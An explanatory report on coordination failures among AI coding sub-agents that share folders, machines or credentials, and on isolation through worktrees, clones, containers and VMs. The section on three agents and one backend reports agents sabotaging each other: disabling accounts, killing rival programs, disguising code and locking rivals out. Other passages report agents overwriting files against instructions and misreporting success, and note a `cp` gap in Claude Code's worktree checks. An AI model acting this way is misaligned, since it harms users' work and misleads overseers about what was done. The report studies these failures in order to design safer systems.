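# Sub-agents that share context or machines: coordination risks and isolated sandboxes

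## Parent agents, sub-agents and what they can share

An AI agent combines a language model with software, called the harness, that lets the model act. The harness sends the model some text, looks in the reply for a request (to open a file, run a command or search the web, for example), carries out the request and sends back the result. This repeats until the model stops making requests. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues, 2026) repeats a practitioners' formula, "Agent = Model + Harness", and distinguishes an agent, which decides which actions to take and when, from an assistant, which responds to a developer's prompt.

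A parent agent splits a task, starts other agents, called sub-agents, to do the parts, and collects their results. Product manuals and papers also call the parent a manager, lead, orchestrator or coordinator. Sub-agents often work at the same time, and then someone has to decide what they will share. Agents that share one set of files see each other's changes immediately but can also spoil them. Agents with separate copies can't interfere with each other, but someone has to merge the copies afterwards. Most of the measurements come from software development and may not apply to other work.

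### How a parent agent uses a sub-agent

An agent's context is the text the model receives as input when it acts: its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has read and the output of its commands. The context can hold only a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent's commands run in a sandbox, an environment that limits what they can reach. The sandbox may be a container, which isolates a set of files and processes within one operating system, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer.

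Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, follows the usual sequence. The parent agent calls a tool and writes a message describing the job, and the harness then opens a new conversation for the sub-agent. According to Anthropic, this conversation normally contains the sub-agent's standing instructions, the project's instruction files, a snapshot of the state of the code and the parent's message, but not the parent's own conversation or the files it has read. If the parent has already found an error message or settled on a design, the sub-agent starts without that information unless the parent includes it in the message.

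The sub-agent then works independently, keeping its searches and test logs in its own context, and sends the parent one report at the end. By default, it runs in the background while the parent carries on with other work, and the report arrives as a notification in a later turn. Users can configure Claude Code to let the parent wait instead. A finished sub-agent resumes with its full history if the parent sends it further instructions. Sub-agents can also start their own sub-agents, by default up to three layers below the main conversation, with at most 20 running at once.

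### Why people run agents in parallel

The obvious reason to use sub-agents is speed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with a parent agent allowed to delegate, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. On 30 randomly drawn tasks to build a software library from a written description, the runs with sub-agents passed 47.2% of the hidden tests after five minutes, against 16.9% for the single agent. They also finished sooner, averaging 19.3 minutes against 26.6. But the final scores were close, at 70.6% and 67.7%, and the average run with sub-agents cost $11.56, against $3.02 for the single agent.

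On a second set of 30 tasks, the time advantage disappeared, and both arrangements took about 40 minutes. The agents had to rebuild a complete program, and the tests ran it from end to end, so no test could pass until an agent had written the file that joins the modules. Splitting the work seems to give early results mainly when the pieces are useful before they are joined. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* warns that the whole job often takes longer with several agents, which use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks. It names thoroughness as the main benefit, since several agents can search more ground than one.

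Limited context is another reason to use sub-agents, even when speed doesn't matter. A model's answers can get worse as its context fills with material that no longer matters. Anthropic gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens to the conversation. If a sub-agent does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs.

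A single agent can get part of this benefit by starting again with an empty context. Lyu and colleagues took code that one agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and continued the work either in the same long conversation or in a chain of new three-hour conversations. The new conversations were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, but the final score was clearly higher in only one.

People also run several agents in parallel on the same task, and the parent, a test suite or a person keeps the best result. This suits work in which checking an answer is much easier than finding it, such as some mathematics or the search for security holes. Two alternative fixes to the same function would conflict in a shared file. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) points out that coding agents trying several fixes change many files in each attempt, so each attempt needs its own workspace.

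### What agents can share

Shared state is anything that one agent can change and another can read, such as a file, a database, a running service or a message board. It helps to consider each separately, because a decision about one leaves most questions about the others open.

Agents copy context more often than they share it. For example, Claude Code can start a sub-agent as a fork, which begins with the parent's entire conversation instead of a short message. After that, the parent's new actions don't appear in the fork's context, and the parent receives only the fork's final result.

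Files are the most visible thing that parent agents and sub-agents share. A Claude Code sub-agent starts in the same working directory as the main conversation unless the user or the parent asks for an isolated copy. Codex sub-agents also work in the parent's folder, according to Lyu and colleagues. When an agent saves a file there, the next agent to open it reads the new version.

Two agents with separate folders can still share a running machine, which is easier to overlook. The compilers, test runners and package managers that coding agents start all use the machine's memory and processor. A web application under test listens on a port, a numbered address at which a program receives network connections, and normally only one program can hold a given port. The machine may also have a database that every agent's copy of the application reads and writes.

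On Anthropic's hosted platform, according to Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, all agents in a session share one sandbox, one file system and one set of stored credentials, while each keeps its own conversation history. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give access to outside services, such as a code-hosting site or a payment provider. Even agents on separate machines change the same account if they use the same key. Permissions can also spread between agents. Anthropic notes that if a Claude Code user answers a background sub-agent's request with an approval for the rest of the session, the approval covers the whole session, including the main conversation.

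The last item is a message channel. In the simplest setup, the sub-agent reports only to its parent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental alternative in which each agent has a mailbox, stored as a file on disk, and all the agents share a task list. Other systems have a forum that every agent can read.

These choices are independent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents, each on its own virtual machine, looked for security holes in 15 open-source projects and wrote to a common forum. In another experiment, three agents had their own machines but were told to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine, each in a different programming language. None of them was told about the others at the start. Something similar can happen to ordinary Claude Code sub-agents working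 in a single folder. The harness gives a new sub-agent a list of other agents only if the sub-agent can send messages and at least one other agent has a name. Two unnamed sub-agents may therefore edit the same files with nothing in their contexts about each other, unless the parent has told them.

The table lists these two experiments alongside two commercial products, Codex and Devin. In *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), Cognition announced a version of its coding agent, Devin, that delegates to copies of itself.

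| Arrangement | Context | Files and running machine | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex sub-agents, as Lyu and colleagues used them | Own conversation | One folder in one container | Reports to the parent, which can send more work |
| Managed Devins, from Cognition | Own conversation | A virtual machine each | Reports to the parent, which can send instructions during the work |
| 45 agents in search of security holes, run by Anthropic | Own conversation, identical instructions | A virtual machine each | A forum open to all |
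| Three agents with conflicting orders, run by Anthropic | Own conversation, different instructions | A virtual machine each, plus one common target machine | None set up at the start |

### Git

Software teams were using Git to work separately and combine their results before agents existed, and most coding agents now use it too. Git records the history of a set of files, and the files and their history together form a repository. A commit is a recorded snapshot of the files with a note on what changed, and a branch is a named line of commits. Work on one branch doesn't change the others, including the one that holds the accepted version, usually called main. Merging combines the changes from two branches. Git does this automatically where the changes touch different places, but stops for a decision where both branches have altered the same lines. A pull request is a proposal to merge a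 branch, which hosting sites display so that others can review and test it first.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a manager agent first prepares a working version of the project and commits it to main. Each engineer agent then creates a branch from that commit, does its part in a separate working folder and submits a commit, which the manager tries to merge. UT Austin's lecture slides *Parallel subagents* describe a looser arrangement from an Anthropic experiment in which 16 agents wrote a compiler. Each agent worked in its own container, pulling the others' commits from a common repository and pushing its own. This kind of isolation is incomplete because the agents still share the repository.

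### Three agents and a web shop

A small, invented web shop illustrates the problems. It has a product list, a shopping cart and a checkout page. Its code is in one Git repository, and its products and orders are in one database. To test a change, a developer starts the shop on port 3000 and runs a test suite. The database stores every price in dollars, so the price of a $12.50 mug is stored as 12.50.

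The owner wants three changes, and a parent agent gives one to each of three sub-agents.

- Agent A adds discount coupons. A customer who types in a valid code gets 10% off, and the checkout saves the reduced total with the order.
- Agent B changes the stored prices from dollars to whole cents, so that 12.50 becomes 1250. Programmers often prefer this because the usual computer format for fractions cannot represent most decimal amounts exactly, and small errors can creep into sums. B has to convert the existing entries and every piece of code that reads them.
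- Agent C adds invoices. After each order the shop produces a document with the price of every item, any discount and the total.

Much of this is new code that can go into new files, and the three jobs sound separate. The UT Austin slides offer a stricter test: two tasks are independent only if neither writes anything the other reads or writes. According to the slides, tasks that share an assumption that is still changing are also dependent, even if their files differ.

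No pair of tasks in the shop passes, because B rewrites the prices that A and C read, and A changes the order total that C prints. The parent starts all three agents from the same commit, where the mug still costs 12.50, and gives each a one-sentence task that does not mention the other two.

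## Collisions in a shared folder or on a shared machine

Suppose the three agents work on the shop in one folder, as Claude Code and Codex sub-agents normally do. pricing.py contains the function that adds up an order. Agent A has to change it for the coupons, and agent B has to change it for the switch to cents. The following can then happen.

1. A opens pricing.py and reads it.
2. B opens pricing.py and reads the same text.
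3. A adds the coupon discount and saves the file.
4. B writes a new version that calculates in cents, working from the text it read in step 2, and saves that.

The file now calculates in cents, but A's coupon feature is missing. Both saves succeeded, so neither agent received an error message, and A's report to the parent will describe a feature that no longer exists.

### Lost updates

Database engineers call this a lost update. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent speeds up a function while another fixes a bug in a different function of the same file. The changes are compatible, and Git could merge them if they were on separate branches. In a shared folder, only the last saved version remains, so Git has nothing to merge. Whether a change is lost also depends on the editing tool. A tool that writes out the whole file replaces everything in it, while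 one that replaces a single passage in the current file keeps the other agent's changes elsewhere in the file.

Ordinary programs run the same risk, but they often read and save a file within milliseconds. An agent takes seconds or minutes because the model generates text between the read and the save. Yang and colleagues point out that other agents may change the file several times in that interval.

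Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, looked for coordination failures in 1,062 runs of the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. The parent agent could start sub-agents in every run. Two annotators read each run independently, and the team counted 804 failures in 650 runs. Uncoordinated writing to the same or related files accounted for 213 of the failures (26.5%), and for 62.9% of Codex's failures.

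A sub-agent can also overwrite its parent's work. In one of these runs, Codex's parent agent had written and built a program in Rust when a sub-agent replaced the main file and the build settings with a different design. The parent noticed and reconciled the two versions, and the result passed the official test. The count of 213 therefore includes collisions that slowed a run without making it fail.

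A parent can try to prevent overwriting by telling each sub-agent which files to leave alone, which is called soft isolation. Anthropic recommends giving each member of a Claude Code agent team its own set of files, because the team works in one folder. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared soft isolation with other arrangements and found that agents frequently broke such instructions and silently overwrote each other's files. Agents sometimes have good reason to break these instructions, since two agents with separate assignments may both need to add a function to the same module.

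### Stale reads

Agents can also spoil each other's work without writing to the same file. Agent C reads pricing.py and finds a function that returns an item's price in dollars. It then writes its invoice code in a new file, invoice.py. Meanwhile, B changes the function to return cents, and the invoice for a $12.50 mug now shows $1,250.00. C relied on a stale read, which is information that was correct when C read it but wrong by the time C used it.

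Liu and colleagues express the condition for a safe save with version numbers. Every file has a number that goes up by one each time somebody changes it. When an agent reads file *g*, the system notes the version it observed, *v*<sub>obs</sub>(*g*). A later save by that agent is valid only if, for every file *g* that it has read,

*v*<sub>obs</sub>(*g*) = *v*<sub>cur</sub>(*g*),

where *v*<sub>cur</sub>(*g*) is the current version. If the file the agent wants to save has changed, they call it a direct conflict, and the lost update is the result of ignoring one. If another file that the agent has read has changed, they call it a stale dependency. The condition is stricter than correctness requires, since a corrected spelling mistake in a comment also raises the version number.

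An agent has no built-in way to notice that something it read has since changed. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the harness adds new text to the end of the context and leaves the earlier text as it was. If C reads a file in the second minute and the file then changes, C's context still holds the old contents in the fortieth minute, with no sign that they are out of date. C gets the new version only if it opens the file again or the harness sends it a notice.

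In one measured case, two agents worked on Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. The repair agent had to find and fix every service running a faulty version of its software. The release agent had to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, called geo. The copy would later receive a small share of the real traffic. The repair agent first listed the services and found three to fix. At 4.5 seconds the release agent looked up which version geo was running, and at 6.1 seconds it created the trial copy with that version. The repair agent fixed its three services at 8.2 seconds. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty version and would have gone on to serve customers. The repair agent saw the new copy in its final check but judged it to be outside the task.

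Giving the agents separate files, or in this case separate services, would not have helped, because the repair agent changed only existing services and the release agent only created a new one. The two agents do fail the stricter UT Austin test, since one wrote what the other read. Running them one after the other, in either order, would have given the right result. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues make this their general standard, so that agents working at the same time should produce an outcome they could also have produced by taking turns. Agents without any coordination passed only 13% of trials on ten test jobs in which they competed for the same objects. The researchers picked jobs where collisions were likely, so everyday work should go better.

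### Git commands and half-finished edits

A shared folder also has only one Git index, the list of changes that will go into the next commit. An agent adds its changes to the index with one command and commits them with another. While a command is updating the index, Git keeps a file named index.lock, and any other command that needs to write to the index stops with an error. berry-sh.pages.dev describes how agents running Git commands at the same time collide on this and similar lock files. This is the mildest of the collisions because the second agent sees the error immediately and can usually retry a moment later. Deleting the lock file is safe only if no Git command is still running.

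The index can cause a less noticeable problem even when the lock works as intended. A plain commit records everything in the index, whichever agent put it there. If B has added half of its price conversion and A then commits the coupons, A's commit contains half of B's work under a message about coupons. Reverting that commit later also removes that part of the conversion. The software company Software Mansion advises agents in a shared folder to add only changes from their own task, but A can follow that rule and still commit what B added.

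Some commands change files that the agent never opened. *Stop Making Your Agents Take Turns* (jpaul.me) explains that a folder can have only one Git branch checked out at a time, and that switching branches rewrites the files in place. If one agent switches, the others end up editing different versions of the files they read. Software Mansion also warns against running formatters, code generators or dependency installers while other agents are working, since these tools rewrite shared files.

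Even careful agents leave the code broken for a while. The shop won't work properly until B has changed every file that reads a price. If A runs the test suite when B is halfway through, the tests fail even though A's coupon code is correct. The same tests might pass a few minutes later, once B has finished.

### Ports, databases and temporary files

Separate folders, which the next section describes, keep agents from overwriting each other's code, but the programs the agents start still run on the same machine. If A, B and C each start their own copy of the shop on port 3000, the first copy to start gets the port and the others normally stop with an error. Microsoft's *Running Multiple Instances of an Aspire AppHost Without Port Conflicts* (2026) deals with this problem.

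The clash is more dangerous when the second agent doesn't notice the error. tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* (2026) describes an agent that connects to the other agent's server and tries to test its own changes there. In the shop, C might open port 3000 to check that the checkout still works with its new invoice code. The page loads from A's copy, which doesn't have that code, and C wrongly reports that its change works.

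Port clashes can also take down services that have customers. In April 2026, the operators of a text-message service received an alert that it was down. Its log showed that it could not start because another program had taken port 8765. *Built from Broken Volume 4*, from qwf-transparency.pages.dev, attributes the clash to colliding agent sessions.

When agents share a database, one agent can break another's copy of the application without changing its files. A migration is a script that changes a database's structure or converts its contents. On gztomas-dev.pages.dev, a developer recounts giving agents separate copies of a project but one shared database. An agent in one copy ran a migration, and the other copy stopped working.

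The same thing happens in the shop when B's migration changes the mug's price from 12.50 to 1250. A's copy of the code is unchanged and still reads the number as dollars, so when A tests a 10% coupon on the mug, it expects 11.25 and gets 1125.

Li and colleagues found 54 cases in which one agent changed something in the environment that another was using. In one case, two sub-agents of Claude Code both put their test files in the temporary folder /tmp/t1. The second deleted the folder and recreated it with its own files, and the first carried on testing with the wrong ones. In another case, a sub-agent replaced the Git program, so later commands in that run used the altered version.

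### Why agents blame the wrong code

A has just written the coupon code, and the test for that code now gives a result 100 times too large. A looks for the mistake in the coupon code, adds a division by 100, and the test passes. B's finished code later converts cents back to dollars before the checkout applies the coupon, so the mug costs 11 cents.

An agent working alone could reasonably have suspected its own last change. The test output contains the wrong number but not its cause. A's context contains A's own edits and, in the ordinary Claude Code arrangement, may contain nothing about B. Roo Code's *Running Multiple Agents on One Repo Is Harder Than It Looks* (2025) describes the same problem with ports and databases, where a port clash looks like a bug in the code and another agent's migration can send a developer looking for failures that have no cause in the code.

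Knowing that another agent is working on the same code doesn't necessarily help an agent avoid collisions. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, gave pairs of agents separate tasks that affected the same code. Each agent's code generally passed the tests for its own task, but the pair often failed to satisfy both tasks together. In 85 of the 155 pairs of tasks, the obvious solutions clashed but a joint solution existed. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent that had both tasks satisfied both in 62% of cases. Two agents working at the same time, neither aware of the other, did so in 16%. Telling an agent that the other existed made no significant difference. Agents that could exchange messages often read them too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

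Agents can also see somebody else's edit and wrongly keep it. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) made small, plausible but wrong changes to code while an agent was repairing it. Across nine models, the share of successful repairs fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The drop was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the conflicting code remained at the end. The changes came with messages from a simulated user, and agents may defer more to a user than to another agent. But the messages also told the agents that the code had been changed, a warning that sub-agents in a shared folder often don't get.

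*Relic* (2026) describes an incident reported by the AI company Prime Intellect, in which GPT-5.6 Sol noticed unexpected changes to shared code and suspected its sub-agents had made them. It then told the agents it was using as research advisors to read files but not change them.

### A queue with limited capacity

Agents can interfere with each other without changing each other's work if they compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic tested this in 2026 by asking agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only a limited amount of work. The agents had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times a second to check whether the system would take their jobs. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

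An agent that asks once a minute is likely to lose a free place to one that asks 30 times a second, so each agent has a reason to ask more often. When all of them do, none gains an advantage and the system has to handle the extra traffic. The system accepted only 117 jobs, so the flood of requests achieved little. That count isn't a measure of lost work, because the system never had the capacity to accept every request.

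Anthropic links this to the agents' similarity. Copies of one model with similar instructions tend to make the same choice in the same situation, whereas a group of people would usually include some who wait. In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a Git branch called "mvp-game-loop". The two sub-agents that both chose /tmp/t1 may be a smaller example. Sub-agents of one parent often run on the same model, so the parent can't count on them to make different choices.

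According to Anthropic, agents might avoid collisions by agreeing on rules in a shared forum, although whether this works would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

### Three agents and one backend

The agents in the queue experiment could all have partly achieved their goals. Anthropic also studied agents whose orders could not all be carried out. In this experiment, mentioned earlier, three agents that didn't know about each other were each told to rewrite the same program on a fourth machine in a different language. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. The agents were copies of the same model working in Claude Code, and the program was a Python backend (the part of an application that runs on a server). In the runs Anthropic quotes, the new languages were Rust, Go and TypeScript.

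Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times for each model, with each run lasting four hours. An agent that deployed its new version would soon find that something had stopped or replaced it. The agents in this experiment did notice that others were at work, but agents on every model soon wrongly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage the others' work while protecting their own. They disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's.

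Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out of the shared machine, for example by taking away their access rights.
- **Passivity:** all but one of the agents gave up and refused to take part any longer.
- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, for instance by standing down.
- **Unsettled:** the conflict was still going on when the run ended.

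Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. About 118 of the 120 Mythos 5 runs (98%) ended in a truce.

That figure describes only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won by force, then restored the others' access and agreed to a truce. Mythos-class agents often locked out their rivals before seeking a settlement. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better, and can take forceful action sooner.

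In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They apologised in commit messages or in notes left on the machine, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents instead held a contest to see which language produced the fastest application. In one of these, the Rust agent looked for measurements that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the other two agents eventually gave up their own versions. Such a contest ends the fighting, but it lets the agents settle a question that the people instructing them might have wanted to decide.

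The three agents had separate machines from the start, which protected the work they kept there. This did not protect the fourth machine's backend, which all three had instructions to replace. They also had enough control over that machine to lock each other out. With fewer permissions, they might still have replaced each other's programs, but they could not have disabled each other's accounts.

Taking turns would not have solved the problem either. If three agents replace the same backend in turn, only the last version is in service, so two of the orders remain unfulfilled whatever the sequence. Taking turns does work when A and B edit pricing.py, because the file ends up with both the coupons and the cents.

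Anthropic compared models but kept the contradictory orders and the shared target the same, so its experiment can't show how often agents with compatible tasks would turn to sabotage on a shared machine. Sub-agents of one parent usually work for the same user, so a contradiction between their tasks is more likely to be an oversight. The shop's parent might tell B to store all prices in cents and C to leave the price format unchanged. If C reports the conflict, the parent can withdraw one of the orders, which none of the three agents in the experiment had the authority to do.

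## How separate workspaces are built, from Git worktrees to virtual machines

Agents A, B and C collided over a file, a port and a database. A parent agent can separate their work in five common ways: by instruction alone, with a Git worktree for each agent, with a full clone of the repository, with a container, or with a virtual machine. The later methods need more disk space and preparation. They also build on the earlier ones, since a container or virtual machine usually holds its own clone or branch for the agent to edit.

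### Soft isolation

Soft isolation needs only a few sentences in each sub-agent's task. The parent might tell A to edit coupons.py and leave invoice.py to C. This takes no disk space and no start-up time, but the agents still share the folder, the Git index, the ports and the database. The parent also has to know in advance which files each task needs. Here the parent can't assign pricing.py to one agent, because A and B both have to change it.

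According to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), instructions are advice that the model may disregard, while permission rules, sandboxes and operating-system isolation are enforced whatever the model decides. Worktrees and clones give agents separate files to edit, but on their own they don't stop an agent from opening another agent's folder.

### Git worktrees

A worktree is a separate working folder attached to an existing repository. The command `git worktree add ../coupons` creates a folder called coupons, starts a branch of the same name and fills the folder with the current commit's files. According to the Git manual (2025), each worktree has its own index and its own HEAD, the record of which branch or commit the folder is on. Almost everything else stays in the original repository, which a small file in the new folder points to.

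If A and B each have a worktree, both can rewrite pricing.py without overwriting the other's version. A's commit can't include changes B has staged, because each worktree has its own index. Either agent can also switch branches without changing the other's files. Results differ on how much this improves the final code. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* found a clear gain over soft isolation on one set of tasks, while Liu and colleagues found almost none on another.

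Worktrees share the repository's history, so each new one takes up only the space of the current files and any packages that the project installs there. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) used worktrees to run four coding agents at once in a search for better algorithms. The agents' combined working time was 3.2 to 3.9 times the elapsed time, close to the maximum of four. In the longest search, about 70 hours of work took 20 hours. The researchers estimated the sequential time by adding up the individual agents' hours, not by running the agents one after another.

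Agents in separate worktrees still share the repository's branches and settings. By default, Git won't check out one branch in two worktrees, so two agents can't easily commit to the same branch by accident. But a setting that one agent changes with `git config` normally applies to all of them. All worktrees also share the stash, where Git keeps unfinished changes set aside for later. If agent A stashes its changes and agent B then restores the latest entry, B gets A's work.

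Returning the agents' work to the shared repository also needs protection. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that gives every task its own worktree. When a task is finished, the assistant sets aside the user's unfinished changes, merges the task's branch and restores the changes. A lock on the repository makes other tasks wait until all three steps are done. Outside a Git repository, the assistant works directly in the user's folder, so several tasks started there share that folder without isolation. Claude Code's worktree option normally stops with an error if there is no Git repository.

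A worktree is only a folder, so copies of the shop in different worktrees still share the rest of the machine. Three copies all try to use the same port, 3000, and they read and write the same database. If the shop also has a mail server or a program that processes orders in the background, they share that too.

### Worktrees in Claude Code

Claude Code can create the worktrees itself. A user can ask it to use worktrees for its agents, or add `isolation: worktree` to a sub-agent's definition so that this sub-agent always gets one. Claude Code puts each worktree under `.claude/worktrees` in the repository.

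By default, the new worktree starts from the main branch on the code-hosting site, so it lacks any commits that exist only on the user's machine. If the shop's parent writes a common function for formatting prices, commits it locally and then starts A, B and C, none of the three will have the function. The `worktree.baseRef` setting makes worktrees start from the latest local commit instead. Uncommitted changes are still left out, whereas Sen's assistant copies them into the worktree and records them there as a separate starting commit.

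A new worktree also lacks the files that Git doesn't track. These normally include the installed packages and a file named .env, which holds passwords and addresses for the services an application uses. The agent or the user has to install the packages again in each worktree. Claude Code can copy ignored files if they are listed in a file named .worktreeinclude. For the shop, an unchanged copy of .env would give all three agents the same database address.

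Once an agent is in a worktree, Claude Code limits what it can do to the main checkout, the folder in which the user normally works. The current documentation from Anthropic lists four kinds of action that it blocks:

- a change to a file in the main checkout with Claude Code's own editing tools;
- a shell command that runs in the main checkout, or in a folder that Claude Code can't verify;
- a command that points Git at the main checkout, for example by changing folder first;
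- a command whose text doesn't make clear whether Git would stay inside the worktree.

These checks don't cover the files that other shell commands write. If an agent uses `cp` to copy its version of pricing.py over the one in the main checkout, the command passes all four. Only the user's general permission and sandbox settings might stop it. A September 2026 version of Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees* still said that edits in one session never touch another session's files. Anthropic has since removed that sentence and added a description of the gap.

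Approvals carry over between worktrees. When a user allows a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves the rule in the main checkout, so it applies there and in every other worktree of the repository, even after the original worktree is gone. If the user lets C run a script that resets the shop's database, A and B can run it without asking. On Windows, the rule applies only in the worktree where the user approved the command. Approvals generally worked this way before version 2.1.211, so older guides may describe them as separate.

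The shared Git data can also carry commands from one agent to another. A repository's settings can name a filter driver, a shell command that Git runs when it writes files into a folder. An agent that can edit those settings could plant a command that Git would run when someone next created a worktree. Claude Code therefore ignores the repository's own filter drivers when it creates worktrees. As a result, in some projects that use Git LFS, an extension for large files, new worktrees contain small placeholder files until somebody runs `git lfs pull`.

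A lock protects a sub-agent's worktree while the agent is running. Claude Code then deletes the worktree automatically if the agent made no changes. Otherwise, the worktree stays on disk until a periodic clean-up can remove it without losing work. Worktrees with uncommitted changes or unpushed commits can therefore accumulate, and someone has to decide what to keep.

### Full clones

A full clone is a second repository with its own history, branches, settings, index and stash. Git commands in one clone can't affect another until an agent pushes commits to a common repository or somebody fetches them. A clone needs disk space for the history as well as the current files, although Git can save much of the space used for history when both copies are on the same disk. Agents in separate clones have to fetch to see one another's commits, whereas agents in worktrees see them immediately.

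Cloning a repository into another folder doesn't restrict the agent to that folder. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a stricter arrangement, in which the agent works on a private clone inside a virtual machine that can read the user's repository but can't write to it. The user then fetches the agent's commits as if they came from an outside contributor. Docker recommends this for running several agents on one repository because the agents share no Git data that any of them can change.

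The protection applies only to writing, so an agent in this arrangement can still read every file in the user's folder, including .env and any passwords in it.

Unless the user asks for a clone, Docker's `sbx run` command gives the agent the current folder with permission to change it. Two agents started this way in the same folder can overwrite each other's files, even though each runs in its own virtual machine.

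### Containers

A container starts from an image, a stored set of files that includes the programs and packages an application needs. Dagger's *Containing Agent Chaos* presents Container Use, a tool that gives each agent a fresh container and records its work on a Git branch. The user can see every command an agent ran, open a terminal in its container and merge the branch if the result is good. Dagger, which sells a platform for running containers, described the tool as in early development.

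Each container normally has its own files, process list and network ports, so all three copies of the shop can use port 3000. In separate containers, the two Claude Code sub-agents that both chose /tmp/t1 would have had separate temporary folders, and an agent that replaced the Git program would have changed it only for itself.

Each agent has a separate database only if someone starts one for it. If a container's settings still point to the developer's usual database, any database changes the agent makes will go there.

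Container images can take up a lot of disk space. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports that the images for two large collections of programming tasks, used to train and test agents, took 295 GB and 605 GB. A version without containers reduced this to 13.5 GB and 89 GB, and cut the average time to prepare an environment from 88.86 seconds to 23.62. A single web shop needs far less space, because its three agents can all start from one image.

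### Why virtual machines have their own kernel

The kernel is the central part of an operating system, which allocates memory, starts programs and controls every program's access to files and devices. Containers on one machine all use the host's kernel, which limits what each container can access. If a program in a container exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may be able to reach the host and the other containers.

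A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program called a hypervisor provides that hardware and keeps virtual machines separate from each other. An attacker who takes over the kernel inside one virtual machine must still break through the hypervisor to reach another. Hypervisors can have flaws too, but they expose much less to the programs inside than a full kernel does.

Many agent services use microVMs, which are virtual machines stripped down to start quickly. According to *Tide* (2026), cloud platforms give each agent a microVM because one physical machine serves several customers and a shared kernel is too weak a boundary between them. This reason applies less to the sub-agents of one parent, which normally work for the same user. Containers can give them separate files, ports and databases, which is enough to prevent the collisions in the shop.

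Virtual machines are also practical because coding agents often need to build and start containers, which they do through a background program called Docker Engine. An agent with access to the host's Docker Engine could control everything that engine runs, so Docker puts a separate engine inside each agent's virtual machine.

### Cognition's choice

Cognition runs each Devin session in its own microVM. Cognition's *The Cost of Building Cloud Agents* (2026) gives as one reason that containers share a kernel, which is risky when agents run code they have just written and try commands that nobody has checked. The other reason is that an agent may wait hours or days for a review after opening a pull request. Cognition saves the virtual machine's whole state, shuts it down, and later restores it with its programs as they were.

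Cognition's claim that containers can't do this is too strong as a general statement. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes a container system that copies a complete running environment, including its memory, processes and files. The system uses gVisor, software that handles most of a container's requests instead of passing them to the host's kernel. The paper also discusses an earlier system, TClone, which copies running containers with an extended version of CRIU, a tool for saving and restoring running processes. Copying containers reliably across thousands of sessions may still be harder than copying virtual machines. Cognition's experience is relevant to that question, but the company sells Devin, and its article tries to persuade companies to buy a cloud agent instead of building one.

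A worktree or clone can't preserve running programs, because Git records only files. *DeltaBox* (2026) measured how long it takes to return to an earlier state by copying the files back and repeating the agent's previous actions. This took 14.2 seconds, mostly to restart the agent and rerun its commands. Copying took only 4% of the time. Two sandbox systems based on virtual machines took about 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save a complete state. That delay is negligible for an agent that pauses once a day, but it adds up in a search that saves its state after every step.

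Each of the managed Devins that Cognition introduced in March 2026 has its own virtual machine with a terminal and a browser. A managed Devin can run the application and test its changes before reporting back. The main Devin assigns the work, follows its progress and resolves conflicts between the results. It can also stop a managed Devin and read the full record of what each one did. The user can open any session and write to that Devin directly.

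Cognition suggests using this for checking every page of an application, replacing one icon library with another, or auditing many packages for security problems. These jobs divide easily because work on one page or package seldom depends on work on another. The announcement has no figures on how often the managed Devins' changes conflict or how well the main Devin resolves them.

### Start-up time and upkeep

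Preparation can affect how quickly a sandbox starts more than the type of sandbox does. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared four ways of starting an environment from nothing. A hosted sandbox service was the fastest, followed by a single container, containers managed by Kubernetes and ordinary cloud virtual machines, which took more than 100 times as long as the hosted service. For heavier work, the cloud virtual machine took only about 1.9 times as long as the hosted sandbox. A virtual machine doesn't have to be slow, since some hosted services, such as E2B, use microVMs.

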